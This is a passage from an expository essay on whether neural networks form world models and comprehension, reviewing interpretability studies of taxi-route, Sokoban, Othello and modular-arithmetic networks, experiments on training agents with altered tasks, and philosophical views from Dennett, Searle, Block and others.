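A dispute about Manhattan taxi routes shows why the difference matters. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) reduced Manhattan to 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, and wrote each ride as an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. They trained networks with the design of GPT-2, an early language model, to predict the next direction without giving them a map. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with slightly altered street lengths, and one from random walks.

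All three models did very well on the usual tests. Their top prediction for the next turn was legal at least 99% of the time, and a linear probe correctly identified the taxi's current intersection in 91–99% of cases.

However, legal next moves can be easy to produce. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a Connect Four board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, on which play continues until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random encodes nothing about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions.

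They therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes have reached the same intersection and have the same destination, a model should accept the same continuations after both. The random-walk model passed this *compression* test only half the time, and the shortest-route model 10% of the time. The random-walk model did almost perfectly on the opposite test, which checks whether a model accepts different continuations after routes that lead to different situations.

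Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the rides the random-walk model generated between 6,400 pairs of places. Their software used real streets wherever it could and added others only when a ride required them. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers that crossed other streets. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct rides at the model's error rate, and the map drawn from those rides looked much more like Manhattan.

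Finally, they forced detours by replacing some of a model's moves with other legal ones. When they replaced 1% of moves at random, the share of the shortest-route model's rides that were valid fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model did much better, but its share fell to 51% when they replaced three quarters of its moves with the legal move it ranked lowest. They concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

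### Inside the same model

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the activations recorded there and subtracted the overall average, which gave each intersection its own direction in activation space. Using these averages, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new rides.

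Vafa and colleagues' probe had already read the position 99% of the time, so better decoding wouldn't have changed much. The new evidence comes from edits. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, just west of its destination, and intersection T lies just south of the same destination. The right move is east from X but north from T. At one of the network's 48 layers, the researchers subtracted the direction for X from the activations *h* and added the direction for T:

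*h* ← *h* + 1.5*u*_T − 1.5*u*_X

If the model uses its encoded position, it should now go north. In 200 such tests, it chose the move that was right for T 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the edit used random intersections and 0% without the edit. In a larger test of nearly 25,000 situations, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections.

The model also encodes where streets lead. When the researchers inserted an intersection's direction and then supplied a move, the signal for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of the streets tested. A separate signal encodes the direction of the destination. Removing it cut the share of the longest trips that reached the destination from 94% to 23%, but over 99% of moves remained legal, so the model's ability to reach a destination is separate from its ability to make legal moves.

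The illegal moves come mostly from losing track of the position. Each layer has only 1,600 numbers to represent more than 4,500 intersections, so the intersections' directions overlap, which is called *superposition*. A signal for one intersection therefore partly activates others. This usually does little harm, because the true intersection's signal is the strongest. The intersections that overlap most also tend to have the same legal moves, so a move is often still legal when the network confuses them.

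The position signal weakens when a taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination. Only 0.1% of training situations were at least 60 moves into a ride and 20 moves from the destination. In rides like those used to build the impossible map, the share was 5.4%, and 57.4% of the illegal moves occurred in those situations.

Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation in both directions. Weakening the position signal and adding noise made the model produce illegal moves in situations where its top choice had been legal. Clearing the interference just before an illegal move cut the probability of illegal moves by 63–90%, depending on the type of failure. Strengthening the true signal cut it by 75% in the failures where that signal was weakest. They also strengthened the signal after every move for whole rides:

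| Test of the random-walk model | Unedited | Position signal strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Rides between distant places without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that end at the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

### What the two analyses establish

Vafa and colleagues define success by output, so a model recovers the street map if it can generate all the valid rides and no others. The random-walk model fails by that definition, and the reanalysis does not change that result. In Beckmann and colleagues' own run of 10,000 detour rides, the model made an illegal move on 25.6% and stopped in the wrong place on another 10.7%.

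The reanalysis does undermine the inference that a model has an incoherent internal map because the map drawn from its routes is impossible. Vafa and colleagues' control rules out errors scattered at random, but not errors concentrated on long rides where the position signal fails. The compression test has a similar weakness. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, each pair ending at the same intersection. The model had encoded that intersection correctly at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that had failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, so the test mostly measured how hard the rest of the ride was. Yetman's account of representation allows a model to have a good map and still navigate badly, since someone who reliably gets lost by holding an accurate map the wrong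 way round still has a map.

The repair was only partial. Even when the researchers supplied the correct position from outside, 28% of detour rides didn't end at the destination. Either the edit didn't fully restore the signal, or the model has other weaknesses.

The close analysis also covers only the random-walk model. In the two models trained on shortest routes, the same method identified 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and both models failed almost every detour ride. Vafa and colleagues may well be right about those two models. Results from the model trained on exact shortest routes also show why a probe isn't enough. In one comparison, a linear probe read the model's position far better than the averaging method (92.3% against 53.9%), but edits along the probe's directions produced the intended move less often (20.5% against 35.5%).

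A forced detour puts the taxi on an unusual route through an unchanged city, so it tests whether the model can track its location on a map that is still correct. None of these tests includes a street closure, which would make the map wrong. The model has no camera or other input that could reveal a closure.

### Planning without a built-in planner

Robot C also searches its map for a route. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this kind of search in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

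The agent learned from rewards alone and had no built-in component for predicting the effects of its actions. Its memory has the same layout as the board, and it runs its three layers three times before each move. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

Researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes on the agent's memory did far better than probes on the picture of the board. Drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as expected if it was still searching during the wait.

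The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists of individual examples. In one level, the agent initially planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have blocked its way through. Within a few rounds of computation, the plan had changed to a longer route that worked.

The researchers used levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They edited its memory to mark the short route's squares as "never" and to add the first step of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested the agent's own path and a box's path separately, and repeated both tests with random edits.

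| Layer edited | Agent's path | Agent's path, random edit | Box's path | Box's path, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits also worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from one set to the next, so the result for the box's path in layer 1 is fairly weak. The other results are hard to explain unless the agent acts on the plan in its memory. Richens and colleagues' theorems don't establish whether an agent computes with the model its choices reveal, but edits like these can help settle that for a particular agent.

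In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same type. Its memory consists of 96 grids, each matching the board. In 59 of them, a high value on a square represents a future move from that square, such as "the box here goes right". Learned weights extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. At an obstacle, the network writes a negative value, which spreads back along the path and erases its last few steps so another route can replace them.

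Unlike Robot B at the locked door, the Sokoban agent can see what is blocking it. Bush and colleagues give examples where a new wall blocks the obvious route partway through a level and the agent forms a different plan, but these examples don't show how often the agent succeeds.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their account by wiping the stored contents of the 59 path grids at each step, which cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 grids cut it by 10.5%, while wiping 37 randomly chosen path grids cut it by 41.3%. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but they used their account to get it to solve a 40 × 40 level, by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4. They found the same kind of weights in four other networks they trained separately. The account is incomplete, since they couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 grids.

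Sokoban suits this design unusually well, because the memory mirrors the board and each move affects only neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a different type of network and early signs of it in a simplified Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

### Three levels of understanding

Results like these don't fit a yes-or-no verdict on whether a network understands something. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) propose three levels of understanding, each based on a different kind of connection that a network can register.

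*Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways one thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. Its strongest responses are all to that bridge. When the researchers fixed the direction's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the direction influences the output, although the edit went far beyond normal use.

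*State-of-the-world understanding* connects things to facts about them and can keep track of those facts as they change. The main example is a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. One move can flip many discs, so the list doesn't directly show who holds each square. Linear probes did badly at classifying discs as black or white. When Neel Nanda and colleagues instead labeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, linear probes read the board almost perfectly. A failed probe may mean only that the researchers chose the wrong labels. Both groups also edited the board encoded in the network, and the network then produced moves that were legal only on the edited version.

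*Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with the rule behind them. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which wraps round to 13. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. It had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle. In simplified form, it gives each possible answer *c* the score

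score(*c*) = Σ_k cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, and the sum covers five values of *k*. The correct answer, 13, makes every cosine equal to 1. At *k* = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, which is almost as high. At *k* = 20, it would score only 0.44. Adding several values of *k* together makes the correct answer stand out.

### Objections to the three levels

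Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who compares the Othello network to a climate simulation. An analyst can find jet streams in the simulation's numbers, but nobody would say the simulation understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz's best reply is that editing the encoded board changed the network's moves as the rules of Othello predict. They also argue that the encoding is simple and resembles the board's layout, but the evidence about layout is weaker because Li and colleagues found traces of the same layout in a control that used random data.

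A more serious difficulty is that language models run many mechanisms of varying quality at once. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines an estimate of about 92 with a separate calculation that the last digit is 5. In tests of logic, researchers found a circuit that correctly processes the form of an argument, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override this circuit. Models are less likely to accept a valid argument if it starts from an odd premise such as "all apples are vegetations". So finding a good mechanism in a network doesn't show that the mechanism produced a particular answer.

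The three main examples also come from three different networks, so they don't show that the levels build on one another within a single model.

Beckmann and Queloz add that a circuit like the one for addition is fixed once training ends. They contrast this with finding a new rule while working on a problem, and cite language models' difficulties with the ARC puzzles as a sign that the models were poor at finding such rules. The ARC-AGI-3 scores of late 2026 have made that evidence outdated, although we can't tell from a score which mechanism produced it.

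The ranking also does not measure the ability to cope with change. The addition network reaches the highest level, but the number 113 is built into its weights. If the clock had 114 hours instead, the network would keep giving the same answers, because nothing in its input would indicate the change and it has no way to revise its rule.

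## Whether training on changed environments removes rigidity

If training makes a network rigid, different training should make it less so. To test this, researchers train two copies of a model for equally long but include changed tasks in only one copy's data. If that copy then handles changes better, the other copy's narrow data contributed to its rigidity. An early example is the CoinRun agents that trained on a few levels where the coin had been moved.

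Ordinary training can also produce the rigidity, which a successful remedy wouldn't prove by itself. Lv and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on demonstrations in which every tool worked. Before this training, when a fatal tool error made a task impossible, the model reported this in 12.2% of cases. After 800 steps, it did so in 0.2%. They also tested the model with replies that marked a tool as obsolete and named a replacement. These replies lowered its accuracy by 8.5 points before the training and 45.3 points after. Part of that difference may come from the trained model's higher baseline accuracy, because a weak model has little accuracy to lose, but this can't explain why the model almost stopped reporting impossible tasks.

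### Randomised simulators

Robotics engineers have trained policies in varied environments for about a decade. In *domain randomisation*, a simulator varies properties such as lighting, friction and weight between attempts, so a policy that depends on one exact setting scores badly. Josh Tobin and colleagues used the method in 2017 to transfer networks from simulation to the real world. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes an automatic version, which widens the variation as the policy improves.

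A policy can cope with varied friction by using one grip that works on every surface, or by estimating how slippery the cube is from the last few movements and adjusting its grip. The robot hand apparently did some of this adjusting. Its weights stayed fixed after training, but its network had a memory that changed as it handled the cube, which let it adapt to physical conditions it had never encountered in the simulator.

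### Terminal agents trained on altered tasks

In a well-controlled experiment with software agents, Singh and colleagues split 8,000 tasks from Endless Terminals in half and used AGNI to make an altered version of every task in one half. They then built three training sets of equal size. The first contained all 8,000 original tasks. The "unpaired" set combined the 4,000 altered tasks with the originals from the other half, and the "paired" set combined the altered tasks with their own originals.

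Qwen3-8B, a small model, attempts each task 16 times during reinforcement learning, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the average of the 16. Only the final result counts towards the score. The table gives success rates on new tasks from the same collection.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Gap (points) | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 80% |
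| Original tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 80% |
| Original tasks, plus predicting the terminal's output | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 62% |
| Unpaired | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 51% |
| Paired | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 51% |
| Paired, with every action labelled | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 41% |

Training on the original tasks made the model more competent but no less fragile. It still lost the same share of its success when tasks were altered, and the gap between its success on original and altered tasks grew by 16.6 points. Including altered tasks in the training data more than doubled success on altered tasks and left success on the originals about the same. Because the amount of training was equal, the original data must have been partly responsible for the failures. Replacing the original tasks with paired data also raised the larger Qwen3-14B's success on altered tasks from 24.6% to 35.5%.

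The training objective mattered too. ECHO (third row of the table) also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. When trained this way on only the original tasks, the model reached a success rate of 26.3% on altered tasks, almost as high as when half of the training tasks were altered.

None of these methods removed the problem. Even the best model in the table succeeded two fifths less often when the tasks changed.

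### Labels help, but rewards for them mostly don't

For the last row of the table, Singh and colleagues used a prompt that required the model to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. The prompt also explained when each label applies, for instance that the model should diagnose when a command fails or an assumption appears false. Adding this prompt to the finished paired model raised its success on altered tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%. When the model was trained with the prompt from the start, success reached 37.9%. Some of this gain may come from the advice in the prompt rather than the labels, much as Ye's instruction to switch tools helped some models.

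Agents that diagnose a change pass more often, but rewarding diagnosis directly can lower their success rate. Singh and colleagues tried three reward schemes, one of which gave a small bonus for each new fix the agent tried after a failure and for a step labelled as diagnosis or revision. Under this scheme, the agent diagnosed or revised within two commands of a failure 88.2% of the time, up from 31.5%. But the share of commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%, and success on altered tasks fell to 25.1%.

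Another scheme rewarded recovery and final checks. Agents checked their work after the last change in 87.3% of attempts, up from 49.4%, but their success rate barely changed, at 38.0%. The third scheme combined rewards for exploring, checking and finishing, and its success rate reached 38.8%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

These results weaken the case that diagnosis itself helps agents pass. The rewards depended on labels and command patterns, so an agent could earn them without diagnosing the problem correctly. Rewarding correct diagnoses might work better.

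### Noisy tools and users

The pattern in Singh and colleagues' results also appears in customer-service and ordering tasks. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents with simulated users who were vague or changed their minds, and with tools that failed or returned incomplete or misleading results. Averaged over six areas, Qwen3-8B lost 23% of its success to such noise before training, 23% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 14% after training with noise. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 25%, 24% and 15%.

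Adding noise during training can help or hurt, depending on how much is added. Chen and colleagues started with clean tasks and increased the noise only once the model did nearly as well at the current level as without noise. At most half of the attempts were noisy, and the training method compared noisy attempts only with one another, so an attempt couldn't score well just because its tools happened to work. On food-delivery tasks under noise, the model trained this way succeeded 21.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% for training without noise. When every training attempt was noisy, success fell to 13.25%, and it also fell on clean tasks. Varied training can therefore fail because it is badly scheduled, which wouldn't show that the original data were harmless.

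### Tasks that change midway

Hui and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,212 demonstrations of tasks that change midway, then used reinforcement learning. Its score on STT-Arena rose from 10.57% to 27.17%, about level with the far larger GLM-5.1. Tasks that become impossible, which an agent passes by saying so, make up 13% of the benchmark but account for 43% of the improvement. The model's success on these rose from 10.0% to 64.4%, while its success on solvable tasks rose from about 11% to 21%.

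Hui and colleagues also had a language model edit the demonstrations to include steps for diagnosing failures, rechecking the current state and verifying the final result. Editing cut the trained agent's average number of tool calls from 32.7 to 15.3. The score before reinforcement learning rose only from 23.1% to 25.1%, and nearly all of that gain came from impossible tasks.

This experiment is weaker evidence about causes than the AGNI one, because Hui and colleagues compare the trained model with the untrained one. A copy trained for just as long on undisturbed tasks might also have improved, simply from practice with tools.

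### Robots retrained on altered scenes

*LIBERO-Plus* describes retraining a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 trajectories, which raised its success rate on the benchmark from 67.9% to 79.5%. The researchers made these trajectories by replaying the recorded movements from the original demonstrations in scenes with new camera angles, lighting, textures or instructions, or with extra objects or image noise. They kept only the replays that succeeded.

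The researchers left out moved targets because they couldn't reliably generate successful trajectories for them automatically. They also left out altered starting poses of the arm. Every training example therefore taught the robot to make a familiar movement despite a change. That is the right lesson when someone repaints the wall, but it can't teach a robot to reach somewhere else when the bottle moves.

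The benefit of retraining was most clearly limited for altered starting poses, which the new training data left out. Success with them rose from 21.7% to 30.3%, which removed 11% of the failures. Some of that gain may come from extra training alone, because no copy was trained equally long on unchanged scenes. With altered camera angles, which the new data included, success rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, which removed 84% of the failures, though the test angles were only about 5 degrees from the training ones. How well the retraining carried over to moved targets is unclear, because the "layout" category combines them with added objects.

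RageVLA, which trained on rearranged objects, shows a similar limit in its trouble with new colours and textures.

### Withholding a whole kind of change

If Robot B practises on locked doors until it always turns back after one failed push, it may have learned how the doors and corridors connect, or only to turn back after a failed push. We would need to test it on a kind of change absent from its training, such as the flooded corridor, to get evidence of which it learned.

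A proper test would sort changes into kinds and train three copies of an agent for equally long. One copy trains only on unchanged tasks, one on every kind of change, and one on every kind except the kind used in the test. If *S*_none, *S*_all and *S*_rest are their success rates on the withheld kind, then

*transfer* = (*S*_rest − *S*_none) / (*S*_all − *S*_none)

If the three copies succeed 10%, 40% and 16% of the time, transfer is 6/30, meaning that 20% of the benefit of varied training carries over to this unfamiliar kind of change. The researchers would repeat the test, withholding each kind of change in turn. Transfer near zero would suggest that the agent has learned a separate procedure for each kind, and transfer near 100% that it has learned something more general.

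The result of testing an agent on a withheld kind of change depends on how researchers divide changes into kinds. A read-only file and a read-only folder call for almost the same response, so high transfer between them would be little evidence that training removes rigidity. Pretraining data for language models also covers most software faults, so researchers can withhold a kind only from later training. Training a robot policy from scratch would give a cleaner test, because researchers could withhold a kind from all of its training.

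Of these studies, Lv and colleagues' comes closest. They altered 30% of the demonstrations in one of three ways. In some, a tool's reply redirected the agent; in others, an error made the task impossible and the agent ended by refusing; and in others, the tools had different names and descriptions. They trained separate models on each alteration and on all three together. The table shows how much accuracy each model lost on three tests and how often it refused impossible tasks.

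| Altered demonstrations | Familiar tool forbidden | Tool obsolete | Tool order reversed | Impossible tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 points | 45.3 points | 28.0 points | 0.2% |
| Tool replies | 30.1 points | 3.2 points | 27.0 points | 1.7% |
| Unrecoverable errors | 38.9 points | 36.5 points | 31.7 points | 99.2% |
| Names and descriptions | 14.9 points | 34.2 points | 10.6 points | 2.1% |
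| All three | 4.1 points | 5.3 points | 9.8 points | 99.6% |

The model trained on altered replies improved mostly on the test that resembled its training. It learned to switch tools when instructed to in a reply, but it almost never refused when no tool was left. Transfer was about 2% by the formula above. The model seems to have just learned more procedures. However, the training demonstrations always included a way forward, so they may have taught it to expect one.

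The clear exception is the reversed order. Training on new names and descriptions brought 96% of the full benefit there, although these demonstrations changed only wording. The model therefore learned something broader than its examples, possibly a single habit of rereading the instructions, because an agent does better on both tests if it reads the current documentation instead of relying on memory. Each of these models saw only one kind of change, whereas the proper test would train on every kind but one, so the table may understate how well more varied training would transfer.

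Singh and colleagues trained and tested agents on the same four kinds of change: what the agent observes, how it can act, what it is allowed to do, and how the environment responds. GPT-5.5 wrote the changes for both the training and test tasks. With paired training, success on altered tasks from a separate collection, TB-Lite, rose from 2.7% to 5.0%, but these were again new tasks with familiar kinds of change. AGNI already labels each change by kind, so researchers could train on three kinds and test on the fourth.

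The ECHO model never trained on a task that AGNI had altered, so all four kinds of alteration were new to it at that stage. It still did much better on altered tasks than the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Some of that advantage comes from greater general competence, since it also did better on the original tasks, but it lost a smaller share of its success when tasks were altered. Learning to predict the terminal's output may have given it information about how commands and their effects depend on one another. To find out whether it uses such predictions when it acts, researchers would have to edit them inside the network and see whether its next command changes.

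## What the evidence permits us to say about comprehension

If researchers edited the ECHO model's predictions and its next command changed as expected, some philosophers would take this as good evidence that the model comprehends something about the terminal. Others would say that only the model's success matters, or that no such experiment could be enough to show comprehension. They disagree partly about what "comprehension" means and partly about which tests are worth running.

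### Whether comprehension is more than competence

Daniel Dennett, who helped to popularise the wasp story, argued that nature is full of "competence without comprehension". Termites, for example, build mounds with ventilation shafts although no termite has a plan of the mound. In his view, comprehension consists of many smaller competences, rather than being a separate ingredient that makes competence possible, so it comes in degrees. His best argument is that animals that comprehend things evolved from organisms that comprehended nothing, and the change didn't happen in a single generation. This view fits an agent that comprehends a floor plan but not cups. However, it doesn't give engineers a test for comprehension, because Dennett leaves open which competences add up to it.

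Robert Brandom and Philipp Koralus care mainly about competence. As Queloz and Beckmann recount, Brandom wrote in 2009 that a student of mathematics shouldn't wait for an "inner light" but should practise the moves until he masters them, since understanding is that mastery. Koralus argued in 2022 that competence is the part of understanding worth caring about, in machines as well as people. Their position is hard to fault when two agents would succeed and fail in exactly the same cases under any change, because an engineer would then have no practical reason to prefer the one that comprehends.

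Queloz and Beckmann disagree with this view. Nobody can observe what an agent would do in every case, so they propose that people use the concept of understanding as a proxy for robust competence, which is slow to measure directly. A novice driver may know to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic also knows that the radiator cools the engine fluid and that a faulty thermostat can stop it circulating. Asking a few questions reveals the difference long before either has dealt with enough breakdowns to compare their records. On this account, understanding is an internal model of how the parts of a domain relate, and it is only one possible source of robust competence. Achilles fights well mostly because of his strength and reflexes, while Kepler predicted the planets' positions because he had grasped the shape of their orbits. Robot B, after training in ten thousand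 buildings, would be more like Achilles, in that its competence would come mostly from something other than understanding.

Queloz and Beckmann also connect understanding with compression. Let *L* be the length of a description in bits, *D* a set of observations and *M* a model. The model compresses the observations if

*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* | *M*) < *L*(*D*)

Suppose a building's records show whether a door was locked at each of 1,000 moments. Storing them directly takes 1,000 bits. If the alarm's history is already available, the rule "the door locks when the alarm sounds" might take 100 bits. If the rule has ten exceptions, recording when each one occurred would add about 10 bits, bringing the total to about 200.

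Compression alone isn't enough for comprehension, because it may capture the wrong structure. A stenographer could shorten a catalogue of planetary positions by exploiting regularities in the notation, but the shorthand wouldn't help anyone predict where Venus will be. A robot policy can have the same fault if it links each scene to one path. Such a rule describes a set of demonstrations very compactly, but it captures how people recorded them rather than how a grasp depends on the bottle.

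Asking questions may also be a less useful proxy for machines than for people. Questioning a mechanic is quicker than watching a year of repairs, but a simulator can run thousands of robot trials overnight, and a language model's answers can be a poor guide to its behaviour. Behavioural tests therefore deserve more weight for AI agents than they get for people. Evidence about internal organisation still matters for changes nobody thought to simulate.

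John Searle held that no functional test is enough to establish understanding. In his Chinese Room argument of 1980, a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent replies by following a rule book for manipulating Chinese symbols. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols isn't sufficient for understanding. To the common reply that the room as a whole understands, he answered that the person could memorise the rule book and still understand no Chinese. Another reply is that understanding could come from connecting the symbols to the world. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a file, then can't open it, and so gets feedback on its use of the word "delete". They add that this feedback reaches the model mostly as more text, which is close to Searle's own answer that a robot's cameras would only supply more symbols.

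Searle's argument is compatible with a functional definition of comprehension. He claims that understanding requires something more, so he could accept that Robot C's map guides its route while denying that Robot C understands anything. Because he would say the same whatever the robot did, his position can't help anyone decide which robot to trust when a door is locked.

Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer wrote in 2023 that the brittleness of AI systems, meaning their unpredictable errors and poor generalisation, is a key sign that they lack understanding. Engineers can collect evidence of brittleness, but inferring a lack of comprehension from failure needs as much scrutiny as inferring comprehension from success.

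### From success to comprehension

Inferring comprehension from success requires two premises. The first is that the agent passed a test, which researchers can check. The second, usually unstated, is that nothing could pass the test without comprehending the domain.

Ned Block's 1981 counterexample is an imagined machine that converses using only a stored table, which lists a sensible reply for every way the conversation could have gone so far. The machine would pass any test no longer than the conversations the table covers, without having a model of anything.

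If an agent could receive any of ten observations at each of 50 steps, such a table would need about 10⁵⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Block's machine shows that success never logically guarantees comprehension, but it doesn't show that a real agent could succeed by lookup on varied tasks. Lookup can come close on a narrow test, as the controller that blended stored demonstrations did on LIBERO.

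Researchers can rule out a lookup table by testing cases it couldn't contain. As Yetman points out, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. Kenneth Li and colleagues applied this idea to their Othello network by leaving about a quarter of the tree of possible games out of its training data. The network still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, which included positions it could not have seen.

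This excludes exact lookup but not approximate lookup. Yetman describes a translator that has stored the French for "kitten" and is given the new word "kitty". It can compare pairs of letters, find that "kitten" is the closest match, and output *chaton*. Yetman replies that such a system still represents features of its input, so approximate lookup is one way of using representations. That may be right, but a system can represent which words or images look alike without representing how one thing depends on another. A controller that matches camera images could handle a slightly moved cup and still have no information about what a lock does.

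The unstated premise also fails in a less exotic way. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why short exams work for people. Let *f* be someone's interpretation of a concept, a function that marks each possible example as valid or invalid, and let *f*\* be the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the error. The researchers call a set of questions *S* a *keystone* if it is a smallest set for which

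*f* ∈ *F*_human and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S* ⟹ *f* = *f*\*

where *F*_human is the set of interpretations that people can have. The guarantee need not hold for a language model, which may have an interpretation outside that set. If the model answers every keystone question correctly but is wrong elsewhere, it has what they call *Potemkin understanding*, after the façades of Potemkin villages.

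"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% when asked to edit one. They also misclassified about 27% of examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly stated that it didn't rhyme.

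People, too, may find it harder to apply a concept than to define it. Mancoridis and colleagues answer this objection with examples of errors that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but a matched test of people would be stronger evidence. Some of the correct answers also rest on judgement, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are out of date, though the logical point doesn't depend on them. Even among those models, how often a model's verdict on its own example contradicted what it had set out to produce varied greatly, with GPT-4o doing so about a third of the time and o3-mini less than 2% of the time. Adding several application questions to the exam helped only modestly, so a longer exam of the same kind isn't a quick remedy.

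In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune compilers and the settings of learning algorithms, and compared how often their actions worked with how often their explanations matched the measurements. In the domain where the measurements revealed little about causes, the rate for actions was 31 percentage points higher. In the domain where they revealed a lot, the rate for explanations was 30 points higher. The pattern may not generalise beyond these two domains, and the 95% confidence interval for the 61-point swing runs from 33 to 91 points. But the results include working actions with wrong explanations and failed actions with correct ones, so neither a working action nor a correct explanation is sufficient evidence of comprehension. Chacón Sartori would also require the action to be based on the explanation, which researchers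 can test only by changing one and checking whether the other changes.

Success on a test can support a claim of comprehension if researchers identify the ways to pass the test without comprehension and rule them out. A robot might, for example, replay a movement, look up a similar scene, or follow a cue that happens to accompany the target. Each alternative they rule out makes comprehension a better explanation of the result, though never a certain one.

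### From failure to the absence of comprehension

Inferring from a failed test that an agent lacks comprehension assumes that an agent with the right model would have passed. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines should separate performance from capacity, as Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance does. Researchers already do this for people, and don't conclude that an anxious student who fails an exam knows nothing.

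Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe three reasons a language model can fail a test despite having the capacity being tested. One is that the test makes an extra demand. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models' grammar in two ways. They asked models which of two sentences was better, such as "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and they also measured which sentence the models assigned a higher probability. Models often did better on the probability measure, because the question also tests the ability to answer questions about grammar.

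Another cause is too little computation. One model had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. The model favoured "jars" when it ran few internal steps, but favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks", when it ran more steps without further training.

Finally, one mechanism can interfere with another. The network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock had already formed its general method while memorised answers were still causing errors on new sums.

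Similarly, a robot that can't turn a round knob will fail at a door that has one, even if its map is perfect. There is better evidence of interference in π0.5, where the arm reached the moved object more often once researchers blocked the direct route from instruction to action. From the original success rate alone, a researcher would have underestimated what the network had registered about the object's position.

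Comparisons with people can be unfair too. In one study, people beat language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and training. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples, they did as well as people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a related bias that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls *anthropofabulation*, judging other minds or machines against an inflated picture of human ability. Researchers might demand near-perfect scores from a network while excusing people's mistakes as slips. Nobody would conclude from the human players' lower scores on the altered Ms. Pac-Man that they didn't comprehend the maze.

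Millière and Rathkopf also warn against *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a network lacks a real capacity if it solves a problem differently from people. A network that adds by rotating around a circle has a general method, even though no child learns arithmetic that way. A giant table of sums is not a general method, because it has no answers for sums it doesn't list.

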